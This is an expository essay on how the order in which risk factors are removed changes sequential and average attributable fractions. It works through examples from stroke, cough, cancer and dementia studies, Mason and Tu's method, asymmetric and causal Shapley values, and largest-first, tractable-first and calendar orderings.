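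The gap for inactivity is widest when it is removed first, because removing it can then still lower blood pressure and waist–hip ratio. If high blood pressure has already been removed, removing inactivity cannot lower it further, so that part of the indirect effect disappears. When inactivity is removed last, only its direct effect remains, and the two diagrams should give the same share. The averages include all ten positions, so a difference of three points understates how far a single regression can be wrong about inactivity when it is removed first.

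Including indirect effects lowers alcohol's average share from 1.7% to 1.4%, because they slightly offset its direct harm. That difference is not much larger than the simulation's random error, which is about 0.16 points for each figure. The difference is larger when alcohol is among the first three factors removed. In the fitted models, binge drinking directly raises the risk of stroke by 83% and raises the odds of high blood pressure by 65%, but it lowers the odds of being in the worst third for lipids by 44%. Some of the apparent benefit may be spurious, because people who learn that they have an irregular heartbeat may cut down on drinking.

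As a simplification, the layered diagram has no arrows between behaviours, so removing one leaves the others unchanged. The *BMJ* article *Population attributable fraction* points out that people who stop smoking may also drink less. If so, some of the strokes that alcohol causes should also be attributed to smoking, but the simulation does not do this.

### Separating the order from the model

A cause can have different shares under two removal orders, and both can be correct, because each order defines a different quantity for the same population. If two causal models give different shares for the same order, at least one of the models must be wrong. A study that changes the order and the causal model together cannot show which change caused a difference in the shares.

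In *graphPAF*, Ferguson and O'Connell show how the order of removal changes each factor's share under one fixed model. They use a simulated dataset based on INTERSTROKE and remove three factors, whose joint attributable fraction is 40.5%. A factor's share when removed second is an average, because either of the other two could have been removed first.

| Risk factor | Removed first | Removed second | Removed third |
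|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 27.5% | 26.4% | 25.4% |
| Smoking | 9.9% | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Diabetes | 5.4% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

The share for diabetes falls by more than half when it is removed last, while the shares for the other causes hardly change. Ferguson and O'Connell explain this by describing diabetes as upstream of smoking and high blood pressure, but their diagram puts it downstream of both. The downstream position fits the numbers better, because fewer people develop diabetes or have strokes in a population without smoking or high blood pressure, and removing diabetes then prevents fewer strokes.

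More oddly, smoking's share does not fall when smoking is removed later. Perhaps smoking slightly improves some other risk factor in the fitted models, as binge drinking does with lipids. Removing smoking first would then slightly increase the risk from that factor. This would also explain why smoking's average share in INTERSTROKE is smaller when the calculation includes indirect effects.

In the same dataset, smoking's share also depends on the model, even when the order stays fixed. Ferguson and O'Connell first used a smaller diagram without lipids, waist–hip ratio or diabetes. With smoking in first place, its share was about 12% in that diagram and 9.9% after they added those variables. This difference of about two percentage points is larger than the effect of order here, since moving smoking to a different place changes its share by less than half a point. The difference between diagrams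 probably comes from imperfect statistical models, because adding the steps between smoking and stroke should not, in principle, change smoking's total effect.

A change of model can also change the total. In *Combined population attributable fractions for dementia are dependent on strong assumptions*, Jones and Dolatshahi (2025) applied several methods to 12 risk factors in a Canadian study of ageing. Some methods added the factors' effects and others multiplied them. Jones and Dolatshahi concluded that the joint fraction depends on strong assumptions about how the factors interact. The shares add up to the same total in every order only within a given model, so a change in the total affects the shares in every order.

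The shares also depend on which causes are included. When Rückinger and colleagues left hypertension out of their analysis, the total fell only from 90.3% to 86.6%, even though hypertension's average share had been 15.7%. The average shares of the remaining six factors rose by a combined 12 points. Age accounted for more than half of this increase, rising from 30.9% to 37.4%. One would expect this if many of the cases involving hypertension also depended on age.

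All these shares are estimates from samples. In a survey of chronic cough among 4,270 people in Norway, Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues estimated smoking's average share at 35.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25.3% to 44.6%. A larger survey would narrow that interval, but it would not reduce the differences between shares calculated in different orders.

### Recent studies

Researchers still seldom publish shares for more than one order. *Global Disease Burden Attributable to Ambient Air Pollution* (2026) divides the change in deaths from air pollution between 1990 and 2020 among four drivers, including population growth and pollution levels. These are shares of a change over time, not attributable fractions, but they depend on the order for the same reason. The study therefore averages the shares over all 24 possible orders. Readers can't see from the average alone how much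 the shares vary from one order to another.

*Life's Essential 8, Polygenic Risk for Type 2 Diabetes, and Dementia* (2026) gives cumulative figures for one order, using data from UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. If everybody had a low genetic risk of type 2 diabetes, an estimated 0.75% of dementia would be avoided. This rises to 2.16% if everybody also had at least moderate scores on health measures such as blood pressure and weight, and to 11.57% if they also had at least moderate scores on behaviours such as diet and exercise. The sequential shares are therefore about 0.8%, 1.4% and 9.4%. Behaviours have the largest share even though they come last, when any harm they do through blood pressure or weight has already been removed.

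The study also estimates what would happen if men did not carry *APOE* ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Removing the variant alone gives a fraction of 36.3%, and the full set of changes brings this to 43.6%. Changing genetic risk of diabetes, health measures and behaviours therefore adds 7.3 percentage points after the variant is removed, compared with 11.6 when these changes come first. The comparison is rough because the 11.6% covers both sexes, but 7.3 is close to the 7.4 points that a multiplicative model predicts (11.6% of the remaining 63.7%).

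## Arguments for and against removing upstream causes first

Many causes do harm by producing other causes. Suppose that A raises the chance of B from 20% to 80%, and that B, the only direct cause of the harm, causes it half the time. With A present, the risk is 80% × 50% = 40%. Without A it falls to 20% × 50% = 10%, and without B it falls to zero.

| Order | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
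| A first, then B | 75% | 25% |
| B first, then A | 0% | 100% |

Of 100 people exposed to A, 40 are harmed. If A never prevents B, 30 of those 40 would have avoided B without A, so their cases required both causes, while the other 10 required only B. The interaction term is therefore 75 percentage points (30 of 40 cases), even though B is equally dangerous with or without A. In a causal chain, the order of removal matters even when neither cause amplifies the other's effect.

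Removing A first measures how much of the harm would be absent if A had never been present and B had occurred at its natural rate. B's 25% is then the harm from B that A did not cause. Removing B first eliminates all of the harm, because all of it passes through B. A's share is then 0% because A causes harm only through B.

Both rows are correct, but each can mislead someone with the other question in mind. A reader could conclude from the 0% that A is harmless, or from the 25% that stopping B would achieve little. Anyone who wants a single set of shares needs a reason to prefer one row. A common proposal is to follow the causal sequence and remove upstream causes first.

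### The case for following the causal sequence

Mason and Tu argue for removing upstream causes first, using the example of smoking in pregnancy. Smoking makes low birthweight more common, and low birthweight raises the risk of mild intellectual disability. Part of the harm from low birthweight is therefore due to smoking. They think that part belongs in smoking's share, and only the rest in low birthweight's.

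They compare this with a standard practice in regression, where researchers enter variables in steps, earliest first. In their hypothetical study, a child's sex, early parenting and adolescent friends explain 30%, 35% and 40% of the variation in problem behaviour when each is taken alone, which adds up to an impossible 105%. Entered in chronological order, the three factors add 30%, 10% and 5%, for a total of 45%. The total would be 45% in any order, so the comparison supports entering the variables in sequence but doesn't show that the sequence should be chronological.

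Confounding is a reason to measure upstream causes, but not in itself a reason to remove them first. If smoking causes both low birthweight and, by other routes, disability, a simple comparison of small and large babies will count some of smoking's harm as an effect of low birthweight. Entering smoking first corrects for this, but an analyst can also adjust for smoking when estimating the effect of low birthweight and still remove low birthweight first. Both orders require this adjustment.

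The causal sequence can still be easier to estimate. Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, divide up the variation in an outcome instead of its risk, but order matters there too. In one of their examples, a patient's social group affects the patient's clinical condition, the choice of hospital and the quality of care. Suppose that something unmeasured affects both clinical condition and quality of care. The data can still identify social group's causal share if social group comes first, but not if clinical condition does, because the unmeasured factor then distorts the comparison between groups. This favours the causal sequence for someone with limited data, though it may not give the answer that person needs.

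Part of Mason and Tu's complaint is about calculations that hold downstream causes fixed, which is a separate problem from the order of removal. In the chain, such a calculation gives A 0% in both orders. Letting B change when A is removed solves this without requiring that A always be removed first. The average attributable fractions are then 37.5% for A and 62.5% for B, so A gets half the credit for the harm it does through B. Anyone who insists on removing A first must explain why A should get full credit for that harm.

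### Mason and Tu's separate line for interaction

Mason and Tu's own method differs from ordinary sequential removal. For an upstream factor A and a downstream factor B, it works like this:

1. Give A its ordinary attributable fraction.
2. Find how many times more common B is among people with A than among people without it.
3. Adjust the number of people with both factors so that B is equally common with and without A. Keep the number of people with A the same, and keep the risk for each combination of factors the same.
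4. Count how many cases would disappear from this adjusted population without B, and divide by the original number of cases.

The share of B therefore describes a population where A is still present but no longer affects how common B is. In ordinary sequential removal, A would be absent. The two calculations agree if the effects of A and B on risk add. If the effects don't add, the shares do not sum to the joint attributable fraction, and Mason and Tu report the difference as a separate line for interaction.

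| Example | Share of A | Share of B | Interaction line | Joint fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated factors, no interaction | 26.67% | 18.33% | 0% | 45.00% |
| Correlated factors with interaction | 14.29% | 29.12% | 6.59% | 50.00% |
| High altitude (A) and low birthweight (B) | 0% | 28.88% | 7.41% | 36.29% |

In another example, two factors interact but are uncorrelated, so there is no link to adjust for and each factor gets its ordinary attributable fraction. The two fractions add up to 33.33%. The interaction line, which is the joint fraction minus this sum, is 19.05%, or 8 of the 42 cases. It is the interaction term with its sign reversed, so the interaction term is −19.05 points. People with both factors had 12 cases, when 20 would have been expected if the effects were additive. A positive interaction line therefore means that the factors partly duplicate each other's harm,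 although a reader could easily think it means they amplify each other.

Eide and Gefeller's sequential method works for any pattern of risks, as does the causal version from Ferguson and colleagues, so Mason and Tu are wrong to criticise it for assuming that causes do not interact. In the uncorrelated example, removing A first gives B its own fraction plus the 19.05 points, and removing B first gives those points to A. Sequential removal counts the interaction, but readers can tell how large it is only if both orders are published.

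The same holds for the example with correlated, interacting factors. Ordinary removal gives A 14.29% and then B 35.71%, which is Mason and Tu's 29.12% plus the 6.59% in the separate line. They introduce this example with the story about smoking and birthweight, but its numbers do not fit the story because they make B less common among people with A. Mason and Tu convert an interaction of 3.33 cases into one of 4.286 by dividing by the ratio of B's frequency among people with A to its frequency among people without A, so that ratio must be about 0.78.

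The altitude example uses invented data on two million births, half at low altitude and half at high. The average baby weighs 3,500 grams at low altitude and 3,200 at high. A baby's risk of death depends only on how far its weight is from the average for its altitude, so total mortality is the same in both places. But low birthweight (under 2,500 grams) is 1.54 times as common at high altitude, and low-birthweight babies are 3.84 times as likely to die as other babies.

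Adjusting altitude and low birthweight for each other makes high altitude look protective, with an odds ratio of 0.86. Mason and Tu's method gives altitude a share of 0%, which is right, since moving every birth to low altitude would not change the number of deaths. This is a good argument against mutual adjustment but a weak one for removing altitude first, because the order makes little difference here. Removing low birthweight first would give it its unadjusted fraction of 34.79% and leave about 1.5% for altitude.

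When factors are correlated, the separate line combines interaction with the effect of cutting the link between them. In the example, the line is 7.41%, of which the interaction term, with its sign reversed, accounts for only 1.5 points. The other 5.9 points come from cutting the link between altitude and birthweight, which lowers birthweight's share from 34.79% to 28.88%.

### Averaging over orders that respect causal direction

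The rule "upstream causes first" does not always give a single order. If A affects B and a third cause, C, is unconnected to either, the rule allows three orders: ABC, ACB and CAB. In the layered INTERSTROKE network, it allows 1,440 of the 3,628,800 possible orders. One solution is to average each cause's share over all the allowed orders.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) developed this idea in *Asymmetric Shapley values* to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. An ordinary Shapley value is the amount a player adds to a team's earnings, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. If each player is the removal of a cause, and the team's earnings are the joint attributable fraction, a player's Shapley value is that cause's average attributable fraction. When the method explains a prediction, the players are the facts about a person that the model uses.

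Shapley values are the only way of dividing the total that satisfies four rules:

- The shares add up to the total.
- If two problems are combined, the shares combine in the same way.
- A player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Two players who always add the same amount, whoever else is already on the team, get equal shares.

An average that gives some orders more weight than others, or leaves some out, still satisfies the first three rules. Frye and colleagues give up the fourth because two facts can be interchangeable as information even when one causes the other. If A fully determines B, and B occurs only with A, knowing either is as good as knowing both. The fourth rule would give A and B equal credit, but Frye and colleagues want to be able to give all of it to A.

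Losing the fourth rule is a drawback when the same method divides a risk. If every case of a disease needed both A and B, equal shares would reflect that, but the method could give one cause 100% and the other 0% based only on the direction of the arrow between them.

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race ahead of eight other facts, including education and marital status. Only one in 495 of the possible orders puts those four first. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for about three percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. Three points is a lot, because always guessing the lower income would have been right 76% of the time. Its value rose because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours,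 which would otherwise share the credit.

An evaluation that adds an upstream factor last can make that factor look almost useless. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) studied 845 people with colorectal cancer. Their model used gene data, the stage of the disease, age, sex and the site of the tumour to predict who would survive longest without a relapse. They measured its accuracy with the C-index, which is roughly the proportion of pairs of patients ranked correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. The full model scored 0.754 and a model without the genes scored 0.731, so on this comparison the genes contribute only 0.023.

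| Factor | Average over all orders | Average over orders with genes before disease stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Disease stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Sex, age and tumour site | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| Total above guessing | 0.254 | 0.254 |

The genes appear unimportant in the first comparison because disease stage carries much of the same information. If genes partly determine the stage, it is reasonable to put them first in the order. But most of the increase comes from averaging over all the orders, which raises the value from 0.023 to 0.130, while the causal restriction adds only 0.043. Van de Wiel and colleagues also warn against interpreting their values as causal without further assumptions.

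That warning applies to the income result too. Both studies measure how much a fact improves a prediction, which it can do without causing the outcome. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows that the results can be odd when the outcome is itself a cause. If X affects the outcome through an intermediate M, the causal order puts X first and gives it credit. If the outcome affects M, and M affects X, the causal order puts M first, and X gets no credit because it adds no information once M is known. Yet in both cases X predicts the outcome only through M. This problem does not arise for attributable fractions, since removing a consequence of a disease prevents no cases in any order.

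### Putting immediate causes first

Frye and colleagues also describe the opposite rule, which allows only orders where every effect comes before its causes. In the chain, this gives B 100% and A nothing. They use a version of it to test for unfair discrimination. Suppose that a person's sex may legitimately affect a decision only through certain factors, such as qualifications. Putting those factors first means that sex is credited only with the influence that does not pass through them.

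Saarela and Karvanen reorder their hospital example for a similar reason. To find out whether similar patients from different social groups receive different care, they put clinical condition before social group. Social group's share then measures its effect with clinical condition held fixed, not its total effect. A hospital needs this order to check whether its own staff treat groups unequally, because it did not cause the groups' differences in health. To measure the total effect of social inequality on care, a government needs the causal sequence, with social group first.

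For this reason, Saarela and Karvanen treat the order of removal as part of the question. This seems right, and it undermines any general argument for removing upstream causes first, because the causal diagram shows what each order measures but not which measurement someone needs.

Knowing which cause came first in time doesn't settle which to remove first either, because chronology is consistent with both rows of the chain's table. If A came first, an analyst might start with neither cause and add A. With B still absent, adding A does no harm, so A gets 0% and B gets 100%. For A to get 75%, the analyst has to start with B at the 20% rate it would have without A, and then add A. Both procedures move forward in time and differ only in what they assume about B before A arrives.

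### When going first costs the upstream cause its share

People who remove upstream causes first usually want to give them a larger share. This works in the chain because most of the cases needed both causes, but it fails if either cause is enough by itself. Suppose that A is upstream of B and raises the chance of B from 90% to 100%, and that either one is certain to do the harm if present. Removing A first lowers the risk only from 100% to 90%, so A gets 10% and B gets 90%. Removing B first changes nothing, because A still does the harm, so B gets 0% and A gets 100%, ten times its share when removed first.

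Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, found the same problem in predictions. They were interested in faults in mobile networks, where the settings of a base station affect the load, the load affects the radio signal, and the signal affects the user. An engineer might put upstream factors first in order to find the original fault. Kelen and colleagues worked through three cases in which this gives most of the credit to the factor that comes last:

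- The outcome depends on two factors together, but neither predicts it alone. The second factor gets all the credit.
- The outcome is the product of two independent factors that vary around zero. The first factor alone again predicts nothing on average, so the second gets everything.
- The outcome is the square of the sum of two such factors. Both contribute equally, but the second gets three times as much credit as the first.

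They then altered the third case so that the first factor also influenced the second, but this upstream factor still got only a quarter of the credit. They conclude that the method is not always reliable for finding root causes. They propose using models in which the factors' effects add. This removes the problem from the model, but the model will be wrong if the factors really do interact.

Removing the upstream cause first increases its attributable fraction only when the interaction term is positive, so one cannot defend this order in general by saying that it gives root causes due credit.

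### Links of zero strength

In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues raise a different objection. They consider a neural network with two yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one input is "yes" and 0 otherwise. Each input is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so the expected output is 1/2 before either is known. When the output is 1, the remaining 1/2 must be divided between the inputs. Learning the first input leaves the expected output at 1/2, and learning the second raises it to 1. The first input therefore gets 0 and the second gets 1/2, so averaging over both orders gives each input 1/4.

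Adding a causal arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second doesn't change how the inputs or the output behave. But the causal rule then allows only one order, so the shares change from 1/4 and 1/4 to 0 and 1/2.

Pearce and Greenland's example of asbestos workers shows how large this jump can be for a risk. Averaged over both orders of removal, smoking's share is 56% and asbestos's is 41%. If the causal graph had an arrow from smoking to asbestos work, even one with zero effect, smoking would be removed first and the shares would become 86% and 11%. With the arrow reversed, they would become 26% and 71%.

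A correct diagram would arguably leave out an arrow of zero strength, but an arrow of tiny strength shifts the shares by almost as much, and real data can seldom distinguish a tiny effect from none. Someone who believes that a few people took asbestos jobs because they smoked would have to move 30 percentage points from asbestos's share of the risk to smoking's.

A better reply is that the shares in any given order change gradually as a link gets stronger, and the jump occurs only because the new arrow removes one of the orders from the average. The chain has no jump. If A raised the chance of B only from 79% to 80%, A's share would be 1.25% if it were removed first and about 0.6% on average, and both figures shrink toward zero as the link weakens.

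The objection therefore applies only when the causes interact for some reason other than the link between them. Among the asbestos workers, 21 of the 35 cancers needed both exposures. If smoking had led one of those 21 people to work with asbestos, that would be a reason to count that person's cancer towards smoking, but not obviously a reason to count the other 20. The rule counts all 21 towards smoking because it depends on the direction of causation, not on how much harm smoking causes by leading people to work with asbestos.

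It is also easy to get the direction wrong. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, give a faster way to average over every order that fits a causal diagram. They sometimes take the diagram from a Bayesian network, a model whose arrows describe how variables depend on one another, but caution that these arrows need not be causal. In the chain, data on how often A and B occur together would fit an arrow from B to A as well as one from A to B. Heskes and colleagues accept the causal rule where events have a clear order in time, but note that averaging over all orders is much less sensitive to mistakes in the model.

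### Loops and causes further back

Sometimes two causes contribute to each other, so neither is upstream. Obesity makes sleep apnoea (interrupted breathing during sleep) more likely, and sleep apnoea can in turn contribute to obesity. Heskes and colleagues use this pair to show that the causal rule then allows both orders, so the asymmetric shares are the same as the ordinary average. Frye and colleagues' version also does not distinguish a loop from a case in which a third factor, such as a genetic predisposition, causes both conditions. Preventing obesity would reduce sleep apnoea in the loop, but not if the two only share a cause.

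An analyst could break the loop by dating the causes, so that obesity at 40 affects sleep apnoea at 45, which affects obesity at 50. Obesity then appears at several points in the order, and its total share is the sum of the shares from each removal. Saarela and Karvanen suggest grouping causes that play a similar role but do not affect one another, and reporting one share for the group. This avoids an arbitrary order and keeps any interaction between the causes within the group's share. However, it does not divide the risk between them, which may be what someone wanted to know.

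Upstream causes usually have causes of their own. Suppose Z always leads to A in the chain, and A never occurs without Z. Adding Z to the list and removing it first gives Z 75%, A 0% and B 25%. A's share falls from 75% to 0% although its effect on B is the same, because A had 75% only when Z was left off the list. Likewise, if racing is upstream of misalignment, whatever drives the racing could take over racing's share.

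Removing immediate causes first has the same weakness, but at the downstream end of the list. B keeps its 100% however many causes are added upstream of A. But if B does its harm only through a further step, C, then adding C to the list gives C 100% and B nothing. Each rule gives a large share to the cause at one end of the list, so whoever decides where the list ends has a lot of influence over the result.

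The other shares can still be correct when a remote cause, Z, is left off the list. If Z affects the harm only through A, an analyst can estimate the effects of A and B without measuring Z. If Z also does harm by some other route, it confounds the estimate for A. Saarela and Karvanen therefore check each share separately against a full diagram that includes the unmeasured causes. In their hospital example, an unmeasured cause of both clinical condition and quality of care biases the estimated share for clinical condition, but not the hospital's share.

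### Whether people blame root causes

Another argument for removing upstream causes first is that people naturally explain events this way. Heskes and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that when events form a chain in time, people tend to give most of the credit or blame to the root cause. But they cite a rival account too, in which people imagine several scenarios and weigh them together, which is closer to averaging over all orders of removal.

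Heskes and colleagues compare the two approaches using a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals, which is rather few for October and many for December. The first approach puts season before temperature because season affects temperature, and it attributes both predictions almost entirely to season. The second averages over both orders and gives credit to both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the average more natural here, but they did not test this on people, and they call for user studies.

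Even firm evidence that people blame root causes would only describe human judgement. It could help someone choose shares that readers will find intuitive, but it could not show that those shares measure the right thing about a risk. People's judgements also depend on things that attributable fractions leave out, such as intention. Suppose that leaving a door unlocked raises the chance of a burglary from 20% to 80%. Removing the unlocked door first gives it 75% of the risk, which correctly measures how much locking the door would reduce that risk. But few people would conclude that the householder deserves three quarters of the blame and the burglar one quarter.

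## Arguments for removing the largest or most tractable cause first, or for using no single order

Someone planning prevention may care more about which cause does the most damage than about where the harm began. According to Mason and Tu, when Eide and Gefeller introduced sequential attributable fractions, they proposed starting with the cause that has the largest individual attributable fraction, rather than ordering causes by causal direction.

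### Largest first

Their example came from an earlier study of chronic cough. Smoking had an attributable fraction of 41.2%, and smoking and workplace dust had a joint fraction of 51.2%. Removing smoking first therefore gives it a share of 41.2% and leaves 10.0% for dust.

The 10.0% is what removing dust would add in a population where nobody had ever smoked. If removing dust always cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion, dust would get 17% if it were removed first (10.0 of the 58.8 points left after removing smoking), and smoking would get 34%. Smoking has the larger share either way, so the order matters fairly little here.

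The argument for removing the largest cause first is that a planner who can remove only one cause should choose the one whose removal prevents the most cases. A cause's own attributable fraction estimates that effect, and each later share estimates how much the next removal would add.

Removing the largest cause first is a poor way to divide credit when two causes are nearly tied. In the study of childhood brain tumours, the attributable fraction was 55.8% for birthweight and 52.1% for processed lunchmeat. Removing birthweight first gives it 55.8% and lunchmeat 23.3%. If a new sample put lunchmeat slightly ahead, lunchmeat would get roughly 52% and birthweight 27%. A difference of less than four points therefore decides which factor gets about twice as much as the other.

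Removing the largest cause first also widens the gap between shares when causes amplify each other. Among the asbestos workers who smoked, smoking's own fraction is 14 percentage points higher than that of asbestos. Removing smoking first widens the gap to 74 points, because smoking's share then includes all the cancers that needed both causes.

### Testing the rule on 100 cases

Largest-first can also fail as a plan. Suppose that three causes, A, B and C, produce 100 cases of a disease:

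| Cases | What would prevent them |
|---|---|
| 40 | Removing both A and B (either is enough to cause them) |
| 30 | Removing C |
| 15 | Removing A |
| 15 | Removing B |

C has an attributable fraction of 30%, and A and B have 15% each. Largest-first removes C and then, since A and B are tied, one of those two. Here is how many cases a planner has prevented after each removal:

| Order | After one removal | After two | After three |
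|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 30 | 45 | 100 |
| A, B, C | 15 | 70 | 100 |
| A, C, B | 15 | 45 | 100 |

A planner with enough money for two removals should choose A and B, which together prevent 70 cases. Removing the largest cause first prevents only 45. Recalculating the fractions after removing C doesn't help, because A and B still prevent only 15 cases each when considered separately. The planner has to compare pairs to see that removing both A and B prevents another 40.

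No order is best at every stage, because C is the best single cause to remove but A and B are the best pair. A planner who will eventually remove all three still has to choose between a quick gain and a larger one later. If the disease would otherwise strike 100 people every year, each removal takes effect immediately, and the planner removes one cause a year, the order C, A, B allows 70 cases after the first removal and 55 after the second. The order A, B, C allows 85 and then 30, ten fewer in total.

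The shares also look odd, because in the order C, A, B, the last cause, B, gets 55% although its own fraction is 15%. C gets 30% in every order, while A and B each average 35%, so largest-first starts with the cause that has the smallest average share.

Largest-first is much safer when removing one cause never makes it more useful to remove another. Suppose that the best pair prevents P cases. Under this condition, the two causes in the pair must prevent at least P between them when each goes alone, so one of them prevents at least P/2. The largest cause prevents at least that many. Removing both members of the best pair as well would bring the total to at least P, so one of them must close at least half the remaining gap. A planner who recalculates after the first removal therefore prevents at least three quarters of P with two removals. (This assumes that removing a cause never produces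 new cases.)

In the example, the planner prevents only 45 of 70 cases, or 64%, because of the 40 cases that either A or B could cause. The result can be far worse. Suppose 98 cases disappear only when A and B are both removed, and the other two require C. Removing the largest cause first then prevents two cases with two removals, when removing A and B would have prevented 98.

The rule is a reasonable plan when several causes must act together to produce harm, but that is also when the causes removed later get the smallest shares, such as the 11% for asbestos after smoking.

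### Tractable first

In the US heart disease survey, being 60 or over accounted for 54.0% of the disease when removed first. No programme can remove old age, so a planner might prefer to begin with the cause that is easiest to change.

The argument for removing the most tractable cause first is that shares should follow the order a real programme would use. Ferguson and O'Connell suggest that sequential fractions may be of practical interest when health measures arrive one at a time, and such a programme will usually start with the causes that are easiest to remove. Suppose a government is certain to ban asbestos and is considering a difficult campaign against smoking. For workers with both exposures, smoking's share is 26% if asbestos is removed first and 86% if smoking is. The 26% is the better guide to what the campaign could add, because asbestos will be gone anyway.

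That argument is good only if the ban is certain to happen, however easy it would be. If the government might take either measure, both or neither, it needs to know the result of each of the four choices.

The Global Burden of Disease project offers some support for considering tractability. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment* distinguishes attributable burden, the current disease that different exposure in the past would have prevented, from avoidable burden, the future disease that changing exposure now could prevent. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* calls avoidable burden arguably more relevant to setting priorities. The project has mostly estimated attributable burden, partly because estimating avoidable burden requires forecasts of future health and partly because the two are probably highly correlated. But where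 death rates are high, avoidable burden may be systematically smaller than attributable burden, since people who escape one cause of death may soon die of another.

This is a reason to estimate what can still be prevented. It doesn't settle the order of removal, because the avoidable burden attributed to each cause also depends on which cause is removed first.

The main objection to removing the most tractable cause first is that a cause's share then measures feasibility as well as causation. Suppose that banning asbestos is easy and getting people to stop smoking is hard. Asbestos is removed first and gets 71%, and smoking gets 26%. If a company then invents a cheap and very effective treatment for nicotine addiction, smoking becomes the easier cause to remove, so its share rises to 86% and that of asbestos falls to 11%, even though the workers, their exposures and their 35 cancers have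 not changed.

A defender could reply that a planning figure should change when the options change. That seems right for a forecast of what each step in a programme will add, but it would be strange to tell workers that asbestos had caused a smaller part of their cancers because someone had invented a drug for smokers.

Removing the most tractable causes first can also make the hardest cause's share much smaller or much larger than if it were removed first. If smoking is harder to remove than asbestos, its share falls from 86% to 26%, because banning asbestos prevents most of the same cancers. In the example with 100 cases, if B is the hardest to remove, its share rises from 15% on its own to 55% after A and C are removed. The 55% figure could help a government decide whether to pay for research on B, as long as the government expects to deal with A and C.

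Analysts can take feasibility into account without using it to choose the order. *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* lists four possible comparison levels for an exposure:

- The theoretical minimum is the level with the lowest risk, whether or not anyone can reach it.
- The plausible minimum is a level that people can imagine reaching, though perhaps not soon.
- The feasible minimum is a level that some population has already reached.
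- The cost-effective minimum takes account of what it costs to reduce exposure.

For diarrhoeal disease, the study's plausible minimum is a situation in which everyone boils and filters their drinking water and keeps it clean afterwards, washes their hands with soap after possible contact with faeces, and lives in a community where more than 75% of people have basic sanitation. Because the study states this assumption, readers who think it too ambitious can ask for another calculation. An order based on tractability builds the same sort of judgement into the shares, where readers cannot see it.

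### Calendar order

Sometimes the causes are already gone, and records show the order in which they disappeared. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, prefers order-independent methods when analysts do not know the sequence of changes. This suggests that analysts who do know the sequence have a reason to use it.

Calendar order has the advantage of requiring fewer hypothetical scenarios. If a country banned asbestos and later cut smoking, researchers could count lung cancers in the years between. The reverse order requires an estimate for a country that had cut smoking but kept asbestos, which nobody has observed.

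But Ferguson and colleagues define R(S) for a population that never had the causes in S, so a count taken between the two policies does not measure it. Asbestos can cause lung cancer decades after exposure, so much of the benefit of a ban might arrive only after smoking had fallen too. A simple before-and-after comparison would then credit the fall in smoking with some of the reduction in cancer that the asbestos ban caused.

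Fractions that include time are better suited to this problem. Eide describes an extension to survival data, which record when people fall ill as well as whether they do. It allows interventions to begin at different dates and estimates their immediate, later and cumulative effects. An analyst could use it to compare the actual outcome with the outcome if one policy had come later or not at all. This still would not give either policy a single share, because each policy's effect would depend on the other's effect at the time.

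The causes may also have no clear order in time. Biewen (2013), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, gives the example of East Germany after reunification in 1990, where unemployment rose sharply and so did the income gap between people with and without jobs. Adding the higher unemployment to the 1990 income structure has almost no effect on the income distribution, because the gap was still small, but adding it to the later structure has an extreme effect. Both changes happened over the same few years, so neither clearly came first.

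Calendar order can be a poor basis for comparing places, even when the record is clear. Two countries could have the same exposures and cancers, but one might act against asbestos first and the other against smoking. Calendar order would give asbestos a much larger share in the country that started with it.

### Partial cuts

All these orders involve removing each cause completely, which real programmes seldom do. Rowe and colleagues, quoted by Mason and Tu, object that calculations that eliminate one factor while holding the prevalence of the other constant "do not represent realistic scenarios".

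Simulations like the one for stroke address the complaint about static factors by letting blood pressure change when people become active. Analysts can avoid the separate problem of assuming complete elimination by calculating the effect of smaller changes. Eide includes both partial and complete elimination among the uses of attributable fractions.

The order also matters less when the changes are smaller. Suppose the risk is proportional to the level of A multiplied by the level of B. Removing A first eliminates all the risk and leaves nothing for B. If the risk starts at 100, cutting A by a tenth lowers it to 90, and then cutting B by a tenth lowers it to 81, so A gets 10 points and B gets 9.

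| Cut in each cause | Effect of the cut made first | Effect of the cut made second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 25% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If each cut is a proportion c, the first has an effect of c and the second an effect of c(1 − c), so the difference is c². Halving both cuts halves the first effect but divides the difference by four. Biewen makes the same point about changes in general, explaining that the interaction is a product of two changes and so becomes negligible when both are small.

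These figures assume that the two cuts reach people independently. If both programmes reach the same tenth of the population and completely remove the causes there, the effects are 10 for the first and 0 for the second, because those people are already safe. If the programmes reach two separate tenths, the effects are 10 and 10. To tell whether order matters, planners therefore need to know who benefits from each programme as well as how large it is.

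Partial cuts do not always make the order matter less when either cause alone is enough to do the harm. If A and B each have a 50% chance of doing the harm, full removal gives the first cause removed a 33% share and the second 67%. Lowering each chance to 45% instead gives shares of 3.3% and 3.7%, so the order hardly matters. But if both causes are certain to do the harm, lowering A's chance to 90% has no effect while B remains certain. Lowering B's chance to 90% then reduces the risk by one percentage point. The second cut gets all the credit for this small reduction, as it would for the whole risk under full removal.

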